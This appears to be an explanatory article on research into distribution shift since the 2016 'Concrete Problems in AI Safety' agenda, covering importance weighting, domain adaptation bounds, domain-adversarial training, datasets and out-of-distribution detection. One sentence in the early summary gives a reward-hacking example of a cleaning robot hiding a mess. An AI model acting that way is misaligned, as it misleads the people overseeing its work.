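# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks and the academic uptake of distribution shift after 2016

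## What distribution shift is and what the 2016 agenda asked for

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. Ordinary training minimises the model's average error on the training examples, a method called empirical risk minimization (ERM). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the subject, explains that this method relies on the assumption that later cases come from the same distribution. When they do not, a good test score before release does not guarantee good performance in use.

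A rise in error on unfamiliar data does not on its own measure how far a model falls short, because people may also find the data harder. The Chinese company Baidu trained the speech recogniser described in *Deep Speech 2* (2015) on 11,940 hours of labelled English speech. Its word error rate was 3.34% when people read newspaper sentences aloud in quiet surroundings, and 21.79% when they read them on a bus, in a café or in the street. Paid human transcribers also did worse in noise, but their error rose less, from 3.46% to 11.84%, so part of the system's rise comes from speech lost in the noise and part from the model. The system's error was also higher for Indian speakers (22.44%) than for American and Canadian speakers (7.55%), but the transcribers, most of whom lived in the United States, did almost as badly on the Indian recordings (22.15%).

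### The 2016 paper and its two goals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016) listed distributional shift as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from the poor design of AI systems. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. The five problems were avoiding negative side effects (a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker), avoiding reward hacking (the robot covers up a mess instead of removing it), scalable oversight (people can check only a few of the robot's decisions), safe exploration (the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket) and robustness to distributional shift.

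Amodei had worked on Deep Speech 2. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, he traced his interest in safety partly to speech systems that performed very well on clean, unaccented speech and terribly on anything else.

Section 7 of the paper, on distribution shift, considers a team that trains a model on one distribution, $p_0$, and deploys it on another, $p^*$. The team has plenty of labelled examples from $p_0$ and few or none from $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues wanted the model to often perform well on $p^*$, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human input.

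The second goal matters because a model can be confident and wrong when the data differ from its training data. A speech system trained only on clean recordings garbles noisy ones and is often highly confident in the result. Amodei and colleagues imagined a medical classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that no doctor looks at the case, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it misjudges where power is short. They also noted that safety checks that depend on a trained model, such as a check that a route is clear, may fail without any sign when the data change.

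A model can miss the first goal and still meet the second. If a speech recogniser cannot make out a noisy sentence but gives its guess a low probability, the user can repeat the sentence. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the paper, described the aim as building systems that are robust to change "or at least fail gracefully". The two goals also need different tests. A researcher checks the first by counting the model's mistakes on labelled examples from the changed distribution. Checking the second requires a signal, available without labels, that separates the cases the model can handle from those it cannot.

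They grew into two research subjects, out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization and OOD detection. OOD generalization is the study of staying accurate on inputs from a changed distribution. OOD detection is the study of deciding, from a score, whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Four months after the 2016 paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) cited it for the observation that classifiers fail silently, and proposed a first simple detector. The same division appeared in a later safety agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), again with Schulman and Steinhardt among its authors. It placed resilience to unusual events under "Robustness" and anomaly detection and calibration under "Monitoring". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*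 (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) observed that researchers pursued the two goals independently.

The second goal later narrowed. According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection looks for semantic shift, meaning inputs from classes that were not in the training data. *COOkeD* (2025), a recent detection paper, explicitly counts a familiar object in strange lighting or an unusual style as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to handle it. This is a sensible enough division of labour, since the classifier would not need to generalize if the detector rejected every unfamiliar-looking picture of a cat. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical images, where it may be reasonable for a model to reject anything unlike its training data.

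But under this convention, a detector should not flag the noisy recording of a familiar word, the 2016 paper's own leading example. A second mismatch is that Amodei and colleagues asked whether the model is performing badly, whereas a detector in the later sense classifies inputs by where they came from. A model can be right about a strange input and wrong about an ordinary one, so a high score on the later detection tests is only indirect evidence that the 2016 goal has been met.

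### Covariate shift and re-weighting

Some assumption about how $p^*$ relates to $p_0$ is unavoidable, since otherwise the training data would carry no information about performance in use. The oldest and best known is covariate shift: the inputs $x$ change, but the relation between an input and its correct label $y$ does not. In symbols, $p^*(x) \neq p_0(x)$ while $p^*(y \mid x) = p_0(y \mid x)$. (Detection papers often use the term more loosely, for any change in how the known classes look.)

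The assumption makes it possible to estimate error on the new distribution from old labels, by importance weighting. Each training example gets the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, which is large for inputs that are common in use and were rare in training. If $L$ is the model's loss on an example, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[L(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,L(x,y)\right],$$

because the factor $p(y \mid x)$ is the same on both sides and drops out of the ratio. Suppose that 90% of the training recordings are clean and 10% noisy, that users will send equal numbers of each, and that the model gets 4% of words wrong on clean speech and 20% on noisy speech. The plain average over the training data is 5.6%. Weighting the clean recordings by 0.5/0.9 and the noisy ones by 0.5/0.1 gives 12%, which is the error users will see. A team can also retrain the model with the same weights.

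The method breaks down when the distributions differ greatly. If only one training recording in a thousand is noisy, each noisy recording gets a weight of 500, and in a set of 10,000, about ten recordings carry half of the total weight. Amodei and colleagues noted that the variance of the estimate can become infinite. If the training data contain no noisy speech, the method has no noisy recordings to re-weight.

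Their deeper objection was that the covariate shift assumption is untestable without labels. It concerns $p^*(y \mid x)$, and a team without labels from $p^*$ observes only $x$. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016), a companion paper from the same month that uses the same notation, gives an example. A model learns to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1, and at test time the definitions of the two digits swap. The images look the same as before, but every answer that used to be right is now wrong, and no quantity of unlabelled images could reveal the change. Labels would reveal it, and in many applications somebody can collect a few. Where nobody does, the assumption can fail without warning, which makes it especially dangerous from a safety point of view.

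Covariate shift can also be handled without re-weighting if the chosen family of models contains the true relation between $x$ and $y$. A single model is then best under both distributions, and the only remaining worry is having too little data to find it. Real model families seldom contain the true relation, but Amodei and colleagues thought that very flexible ones, such as large neural networks, might come close enough. They suggested studying whether bootstrapping (refitting a model on resampled data to see how much it varies) could estimate a model's performance on new data. They did not think flexibility was a full answer. Even a family of every possible computer program would leave a gap, because a finite amount of data lets a learner choose only among programs up to a certain length.

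Another possible assumption is that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays fixed, for example when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. This is easier to test because the new patients' symptoms must then be a mixture of the old patterns, and unlabelled records can show if this is false. However, methods of this kind must model the inputs themselves, and they can do very badly when that model is wrong.

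### Assuming less

Section 7 proposes partially specified models, since a fully correct model is probably out of reach. These models make assumptions about some features of the data and none about the rest. This part of the section reads least like later work on the subject. The paper's example is a linear regression, $y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v$, in which the noise $v$ averages zero at every value of $x$ but may otherwise have any distribution. The average of $y$ at each $x$ is then $\langle w^*, x\rangle$, so the same $w^*$ minimises the squared error however the inputs are distributed. The relation must still be linear on average and must be the same in the training and test data.

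Econometricians had built many tools on this idea, including instrumental variables and the generalized method of moments, which finds parameters by solving equations that certain averages must satisfy. Amodei and colleagues found the approach promising but were unsure whether it could extend beyond simple problems or cautious predictions. They connected it to contracts in software engineering, which state the conditions under which a component will work. The implicit contract of most learned models is that the training and test distributions are identical, which is rare and hard to check. A partial model would need them to match only in the respects it specifies.

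The same thinking gives a way to estimate a model's error with no labels at all, a task known as unsupervised risk estimation. The trick is to use agreement. Take three classifiers that answer yes or no, each from a different part of the input, and suppose that their mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, and equally likely whichever answer is true. Write the answers $f_1, f_2, f_3$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $a_i$ be the average of $f_i$ times the truth, so that an accuracy of 90% means $a_i = 0.8$. The average of $f_1 f_2$ is then $a_1 a_2$, and likewise for the other pairs, which gives

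$$a_1^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1 f_2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_1 f_3]}{\mathbb{E}[f_2 f_3]}.$$

The right-hand side can be computed without labels. If each pair of classifiers agrees on 82% of inputs, each average is 0.64 and $a_1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8, which means the classifier is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Choosing between the two is the same problem as with the swapped digits.

Steinhardt and Liang extended this idea to many classes and to the graded losses used in training neural networks. The number of unlabelled examples they needed grew roughly with the cube of the number of classes and did not depend on the size of the input. They resolved the ambiguity by reporting the error under the matching of labels that made it lowest. The approach is attractive for safety because $p^*$ need not be close to $p_0$. Even if the data look nothing like the training set and the model is useless on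 them, the estimate can be sound, since the estimate only has to be large. Independence is a demanding condition, though. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, and a writer's habit affects several parts of the image at once. Steinhardt and Liang could accommodate this only by letting the parts depend on a finer subclass of the label.

### Several training distributions, and what to do after an alarm

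A more practical proposal was to train a model on several distributions at once, in the hope that if it performed well on all of them, it would also perform well on a new one. Amodei and colleagues cited Deep Speech 2 as evidence. Its builders had added noise to 40% of the training utterances, and its error on speech from real noisy places was 21.79%, compared with 67.94% for its predecessor. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the noise, because the newer system also had a larger network and more varied data. *Deep Speech 2* also reports that more data of the same mixture barely narrowed the relative gap between noisy and regular speech. As the training set grew from 120 to 12,000 hours, the error fell from 29.23% to 8.46% on a regular development set and from 50.97% to 13.59% on a noisy one, but the noisy error was 60% to 75% higher at every size. Amodei and colleagues accordingly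 asked for stress tests on distributions substantially different from any in the training set, and thought that a model would probably still need to recognise inputs too novel for it to predict well.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considered what a system should do after it detects an out-of-distribution input. The natural response is to ask a person, but when a model produces a whole transcript or a parse, it may be unclear what to ask, and sometimes there is no time. Control theory offered ways to fall back on a conservative policy that is known to be safe, but the paper reported no known work combining these with methods for detecting out-of-distribution failures. Agents that act in the world have more options. For example, a robot can move closer to a speaker it cannot hear, try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting first, or practice listening to accented speech.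 The paper described this area as mostly unexplored.

### The proposed experiments

The main experiment it suggested was again in speech recognition. Researchers would train a state-of-the-art recogniser on a standard dataset and try to make it well calibrated on other test sets, such as noisy and accented speech. If a recogniser is well calibrated, about 70% of the words to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. The recogniser could still transcribe noisy speech poorly, as long as it was no longer overconfident about it and did not lose accuracy on the original data.

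Amodei and colleagues also wanted a single method that would let models in speech, sentiment analysis and computer vision consistently estimate their own performance, or bounds on it, on new distributions. Finally, they proposed an environment in which a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and reward, must interpret speech as part of a larger task and respond sensibly to its own estimate of its transcription errors.

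These proposals were sketches. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" pointed to existing corpora but supplied no new dataset, no metric for comparing methods and no baseline result. Researchers had to settle all three before they could work on the problem, and Hendrycks and Gimpel did so for out-of-distribution detection in October 2016.

### The older fields it named

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presented distributional shift as a problem that other fields had already studied. It listed related work in change detection (finding the point at which a stream of data begins to behave differently), anomaly detection (finding data points that do not fit the normal pattern), hypothesis testing, transfer learning (carrying over what a model has learned from one task or dataset to another) and several other areas, and said that a full review would take a paper in itself. The references for section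 7 include a 1988 survey of change detection, Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper on weighting under covariate shift, the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, and econometrics going back to 1949. The paper also noted that distributional shift and safe exploration already had a sizable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less.

In announcing the paper, OpenAI also acknowledged that many of the problems were not new, and Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that machine learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of them. Amodei said in an interview published by Conn that the earlier work was scattered across parts of the literature that had little to do with one another, and that much of it was old and tied to particular applications. He wanted to bring it together and update it for neural networks.

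## Domain adaptation and dataset shift research before 2016

Much of the older research on distribution shift was called domain adaptation. In domain adaptation, a model is trained on labelled data from a source domain for use in a known target domain, from which some data, usually unlabelled, is available. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter. The provider has labelled email from its current users and wants a filter for a new user, who receives different mail and has marked little or none of it as spam. In the notation of the 2016 agenda, the source is $p_0$ and the target is $p^*$, but here the provider already knows which $p^*$ it will face and has a sample of the inputs.

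By mid-2016, research on domain adaptation and dataset shift was an established field with its own theory, methods and datasets. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (Zhang and Gao, 2019) lists at least five surveys of transfer learning and domain adaptation published between 2010 and 2015.

### Re-weighting and an objection to it

The importance weights that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed in 2016 go back to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. Shimodaira's main point, which "Concrete Problems" took up, was that the weights matter only when the model is too simple to express the true relation between input and output. Suppose a statistician fits a straight line to data from a curve. The best line depends on where along the curve the data lie, so a line that fits the training inputs well may fit later inputs badly. Weighting the training data makes the line fit better in the region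 where people will use it.

Shimodaira revisited the method with Takafumi Kanamori in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. With unlimited data the weights remove the bias of the simple model, but in samples of realistic size they make the fit more variable. A compromise is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, for instance, a weight of 500 shrinks to about 22. Kanamori and Shimodaira gave a criterion for balancing bias and variance.

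The book grew out of a workshop at the 2006 NIPS conference, one of the main meetings in machine learning. Its subject is wider than covariate shift: dataset shift covers any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Amos Storkey's opening chapter sorts the causes into six kinds:

- simple covariate shift, in which only the inputs change;
- prior probability shift, in which only the frequencies of the outputs change;
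- sample selection bias, in which an unknown process keeps some cases out of the data;
- imbalanced data, in which the modeller changes the proportions on purpose, for convenience;
- domain shift, in which the measurements change, as with a new camera;
- source component shift, in which the data come from several components whose shares change.

The last of these is close to what later benchmarks call subpopulation shift.

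Storkey doubted that covariate shift calls for any correction. He gave the example of a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but it does not change the risk of somebody whose habits stay the same, so a correct model needs no adjustment. On this view, weighting training examples helps only because it lets a simple model fit well in one region and badly elsewhere, which Storkey called a computational benefit rather than a modelling one. The argument is sound, except that it gives no help in regions without training data.

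One chapter of the book dropped the assumption that the target is known. Amir Globerson and co-authors treated the shift as a game in which one player builds a classifier and an adversary then deletes the input features whose loss will hurt it most. They trained their classifier for the worst such deletion. On handwritten digits and spam, it did better than a standard support vector machine (a common classifier of the time) when features were missing. They had to specify the kind of damage in advance, but not which features would be deleted.

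### A bound on the target error

The theory that most shaped later methods first appeared in 2006, when Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, asked when a classifier trained on one domain can work on another. The 2010 article gives the usual form of the answer. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the family of classifiers under consideration, each of which answers 0 or 1, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target. Then for every $h$ in the family,

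$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{D}_S, \mathcal{D}_T) + \lambda .$$

When researchers estimate the divergence from samples, they must add a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the ordinary kind, which a team can estimate from its labelled data.

The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares the source and target input distributions without using labels. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues chose this measure because more familiar distances between arbitrary distributions cannot be estimated from finite samples. The divergence also ignores differences between the distributions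 that do not affect how the classifiers in the family behave.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source error and target error of $h^*$, the classifier in the family that makes this sum smallest.

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms combine and why the bound is true. Suppose $h$ is wrong on 5% of source inputs, and $h^*$ is wrong on 2% of source inputs and 3% of target inputs, so $\lambda$ is 5%. Suppose also that the divergence is 0.2, so the rate at which any two classifiers disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between the domains. The classifiers $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most 7% of source inputs and therefore on at most 17% of target inputs. Since $h^*$ is wrong on 3% of target inputs, $h$ is wrong on at most 20%, which is the sum of its source error (5%), half the divergence (10%)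 and $\lambda$ (5%).

Researchers can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, using 0 for source and 1 for target in place of the original labels. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimate is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. This gives 0 for a classifier that can only guess, 1.2 for one that errs on 20% of inputs, and 2 for a perfect one. The same method can test whether a shift has happened, but it requires a sample of new inputs and cannot be applied to a single input.

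The bound gives only a weak guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on product reviews and warned that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical values. For two of their source domains, books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half. They also estimated the divergence by training a domain classifier, which gives a lower limit, while a valid bound requires an upper limit that is too hard to compute. They presented the bound as a guide to what matters, and it worked better for that purpose, since more distant source domains led to higher error on the target.

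They used the same theory to ask how to combine many source labels with a few target labels, and found that under some conditions it is best to ignore the source data. For a linear classifier on 1,600 features, and a divergence chosen to resemble the review data, they calculated that this happens with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, however plentiful the source data. A biased source cannot reduce the error below a certain level, and with that many target labels, the target data alone can.

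### Why similar inputs guarantee nothing

Researchers can measure the source error and estimate the divergence, but they cannot measure $\lambda$ without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged this and remarked that anyone with enough target labels to estimate $\lambda$ well would not need to adapt a source classifier. For product reviews, they argued that $\lambda$ was small because a single classifier that gives positive weights to positive words and negative weights to negative ones should work for any product.

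Without an argument that $\lambda$, the lowest combined error of any single classifier on the two domains, is small, a small divergence does not guarantee low target error. In Steinhardt and Liang's swapped-digits example, the divergence is zero, but a perfect source classifier is wrong about every target image. The bound still holds because any classifier that is right about an image in one domain is wrong about it in the other, so $\lambda$ equals 1.

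Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that the covariate shift assumption does not rule out such cases. For example, suppose the inputs are points on a line, with source and target points alternating at tiny intervals, and every source point has the label 1 and every target point the label 0. No point has two labels, so the covariate shift assumption holds. If the family contains only classifiers that cut the line at one place, none of them can separate the domains, and the divergence is close to zero. Yet the classifier that assigns 1 to every point makes no errors on the source and is always wrong on the target.

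*Impossibility Theorems* also shows that a good joint classifier and covariate shift are not enough for adaptation to succeed when the source and target inputs differ too much. More troubling for practice, re-weighting can greatly improve the result on one task and badly damage it on another, even when the two tasks look identical in all the data the learner receives. Two years later, Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But they proved that unlabelled target data can help, because it can make up most of the large sample and is easier to obtain.

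These results support the complaint in the 2016 agenda that the usual assumptions cannot be tested without labels. The bound replaces the assumption that the two domains share a labelling rule with an assumption about $\lambda$ that is just as hard to check.

### Domain-adversarial training

Researchers could still use neural networks to reduce two of the terms. The estimate of the divergence depends on how well a classifier can tell the source and target domains apart, so the divergence between a network's representations is small if inputs from both domains look alike in them. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) trained a network to learn such representations along with its main task in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, which was published at a conference in 2015.

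The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each input, such as an image, into a list of numbers. A label classifier predicts the class from those numbers. A domain classifier predicts from the same numbers whether the input came from the source or target domain.

Each training step uses 128 images, half from the labelled source and half from the unlabelled target. All of them pass through the feature extractor. The label classifier predicts classes for the source images only, because only those have labels, and the domain classifier predicts the domain of every image. This gives a label loss $L_y$ and a domain loss $L_d$.

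Ordinary training then works backwards through the network and computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The label classifier changes so as to reduce $L_y$, and the domain classifier changes so as to reduce $L_d$. On its way from the domain classifier to the feature extractor, the gradient passes through a gradient reversal layer, which multiplies it by a negative number, $-\alpha$. The parameters $\theta_f$ of the feature extractor therefore change by the rule

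$$\theta_f \;\leftarrow\; \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right),$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the step. The minus sign inside the brackets is the whole method. With a plus sign, the feature extractor would learn to help the domain classifier. With the minus sign it learns features that help to recognise the class and make the domain harder to recognise.

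If the source images have black backgrounds and the target images have coloured ones, the domain classifier soon relies on any feature that responds to background colour. The reversed gradient weakens that feature, and the label classifier's gradient does not counteract this, because background colour does not help identify the digit. The domain classifier then comes to rely on another difference, and the process repeats. Early in training the domain classifier's signal is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky started $\alpha$ at 0 and raised it towards 1, passing 0.9 about three tenths of the way through training.

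They tested the method on images of digits and traffic signs. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M consists of the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and GTSRB contains real traffic signs of 43 types. The table gives the share of target images that each network classified correctly.

| Source and target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial training | Training on labelled target data |
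|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic signs to GTSRB | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

These gains are large for a method that uses no target labels, although three of the four results are still more than ten points below what training with those labels would have achieved. The method failed in the opposite direction, from the plain digits of MNIST to the varied digits of SVHN, and Ganin and Lempitsky knew of no other unsupervised method that succeeded.

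In a longer article, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) derived the training objective from a theoretical bound on target error and noted that this error can be low only if some classifier does well on both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) later showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that aligning the features can itself make such a classifier impossible.

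Their example has source inputs spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2, and target inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either domain, so $\lambda$ is 0. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 and become impossible to tell apart. But the source points with label 1 lie in the upper half of that interval, and the target points with label 1 lie in the lower half. The source and target errors of any classifier that uses these features therefore sum to 100%, so reducing its source error increases its target error by the same amount.

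Without target labels, Ganin and Lempitsky had to choose their settings indirectly. They reported that adaptation usually succeeded when the source error was low and the domain classifier's error was high, but the counterexample meets both conditions perfectly.

A more ordinary cause of failure is a change in how common the classes are. Suppose half of the source cases are positive but only a tenth of the target cases are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them must label the same share of cases positive in each. Its error rates in the two domains therefore add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

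### Product reviews and office objects

The two best-known datasets from this period were small. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied Amazon reviews of different types of product, where the task is to decide whether a review is favourable. People praise a novel and a deep fryer in different words, and labelling reviews for every type of product would be impractical. Ben-David and colleagues used five product types from this collection: books, DVDs, electronics, clothing, and kitchen and household goods. Reviews with one or two stars counted as negative and those with four or five as positive. Each type had 1,600 labelled reviews and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled ones.

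The standard image dataset was Office-31. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues introduced it in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (2010), which they described as one of the first studies of domain shift in object recognition. According to the dataset's page, *Domain Adaptation for Object recognition*, it holds 4,652 images of 31 kinds of office object. The images come from three domains: web pictures (usually called the Amazon domain), digital SLR photographs, and webcam images.

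The largest domain has 2,817 images, or about 90 for each kind of object. This was too few to train a deep network, so Ganin and Lempitsky started from one already trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of web photographs, which makes the results harder to interpret. Between the SLR camera and the webcam, an earlier network with ImageNet training and no adaptation already scored 91.5%, and domain-adversarial training reached 94.0%. Going from Amazon pictures to the webcam was harder, and the scores were 52.2% and 67.3%. The benchmark had only one commonly used pair of domains on which adaptation could make much difference.

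### Dataset bias and unseen domains

Researchers deliberately chose domains that differed for these collections. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros asked whether ordinary computer vision datasets, which were all supposed to represent the visual world, differed as well. They trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Ben-David and colleagues used the same kind of test to estimate divergence.

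Torralba and Efros then trained classifiers to recognise cars on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. The average score (average precision, which rewards ranking pictures with cars above the rest) was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Differences in difficulty between the datasets cannot explain the drop, because every dataset served as both a familiar and an unfamiliar test. A good score on a standard test set was therefore poor evidence of how well a classifier would do on other pictures of the same objects. The 2016 agenda made a similar point about speech five years later.

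Domain adaptation could not fully solve this problem, because the user of a car detector may not know in advance what pictures it will have to process. Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott gave an early statement of this harder task in 2011. They applied it to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures individual cells in a sample such as blood. Experts have labelled the cells of several patients, and the laboratory wants to use them to train a classifier before the next patient arrives, although that patient's measurements will follow a somewhat different distribution.

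*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) used the term "domain generalization", which is still the name for the task of training on several distributions in order to do well on one never seen in training. Its algorithm, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis, looks for a transformation of the inputs that makes the training domains as similar as possible while preserving the relation between input and output. In their supporting analysis, reducing the dissimilarity between domains improves expected performance on new ones.

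The reasoning requires the new domain to resemble the old ones in the way they resemble each other. The number of domains therefore matters as well as the number of examples. Ten patients provide only ten observations of how patients differ, even if each sample contains thousands of cells. Training on several distributions at once, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested, therefore already had a name, an algorithm and some theory. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) later reviewed a decade of such methods.

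### What the field lacked

The field had few tests of the situation that most concerned Amodei and colleagues, in which a system meets a distribution its builders did not foresee. In the usual adaptation experiment, the learner receives inputs from the target domain during training. On Office-31, Ganin and Lempitsky gave their network every target image without its label, then scored it on that domain. This is a fair test for a spam filter, because its provider can collect a new user's mail and retrain. It does not measure how well a speech recogniser handles an accent that was absent from its training data. Research on domain generalization did study performance on domains unseen in training, but before 2016 it had no large, widely shared benchmark.

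The early datasets were also small. In *WILDS*, a later collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) list the product reviews, Office-31 and the flow cytometry data among early datasets that are no longer widely used, partly because they tend to be much smaller than modern ones. The Amazon dataset in WILDS has 539,502 reviews from 2,586 users, while the five product types in the 2010 experiments had 8,000 labelled reviews in total. Size cannot be the only reason, since the smallest dataset in WILDS has 6,515 images, not many more than Office-31. But those images come from 47 combinations of place and time, whereas Office-31 has only three domains, too few to give much evidence of whether a method would work on a new one.

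## Anomaly, novelty and open-set detection before 2016

Domain adaptation requires a sample of the target data, but a classifier in use often has to judge one input at a time, without warning that its data have changed. Several older lines of research addressed this problem by scoring how doubtful or unfamiliar each input was.

### The reject option

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and handing the case to a person has a loss of $c$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, the expected loss from answering is $1-p$, so the classifier should answer only when $1-p$ is less than $c$. With $c = 0.2$, it answers when $p$ is above 80% and otherwise rejects. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule does not need exact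 probabilities, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

Chow's rule uses the largest of the classifier's probabilities as its score. Chow derived it assuming that the true probabilities are known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and co-workers later showed that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

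A second difficulty is that the probabilities cover only the known classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the right answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. Chow's rule suits ambiguity rejection. A classifier that knows only dogs and birds divides 100% of the probability between them even when the picture shows a lorry, and the split may be far from even, so the rule might not reject the picture.

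The two kinds of rejection also favour different designs. A filter that uses only the input can detect novelty and works with any classifier, but it has no information about where that classifier goes wrong. A rejector that uses the classifier's output can detect ambiguity only as reliably as the classifier's confidence measure allows.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

The one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and co-authors introduced in 1999, learns from examples of a single class. It does not need examples of anything abnormal. Given $m$ training examples $x_i$, it solves

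$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{\nu m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\xi_i - \rho \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

Here $\Phi$ maps each example into a new space using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The method finds a plane in that space that separates most of the examples from the origin. An example on the wrong side incurs a penalty $\xi_i$, and $\nu$ controls roughly what share of the examples can be there. The score of a new input is $w\cdot\Phi(x)-\rho$, and a negative score marks the input as unfamiliar. With the usual Gaussian kernel, an input unlike every training example has almost zero similarity to all of them, so $w\cdot\Phi(x)$ is close to zero and the score is negative. A related method, support vector data description, encloses most of the examples in the smallest possible sphere.

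Both methods assume that the kernel measures the kind of similarity that matters for the task, which is hard to check without abnormal examples. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) write that researchers often chose the kernel's settings ad hoc and that Gaussian kernels tended to fit the training data too closely. They thought this was one of the main reasons the method was little used in computer vision.

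Anomaly detection was a much larger field. A widely used survey by Varun Chandola and co-authors in 2009 distinguished single anomalous points, points that are anomalous only in context (30 °C in January), and groups of points that are anomalous only together. In 2014 Marco Pimentel and co-authors reviewed novelty detection, which tests new inputs against a model of normal data. They sorted the methods into those based on probability, distance, the error in reconstructing an input, a boundary around the data, or information content.

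Three common detectors show how the scores differ. Each takes a table of numbers without labels.

| Detector | Score for a point | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Gaussians | Low probability under a model fitted to all the data | Anomalies lie where data are sparse |
| Local outlier factor | Distance to its nearest neighbours, relative to their distances from their own neighbours | Anomalies are more isolated than the points around them |
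| Isolation forest | How few random cuts separate it from the rest | Anomalies are easy to cut off |

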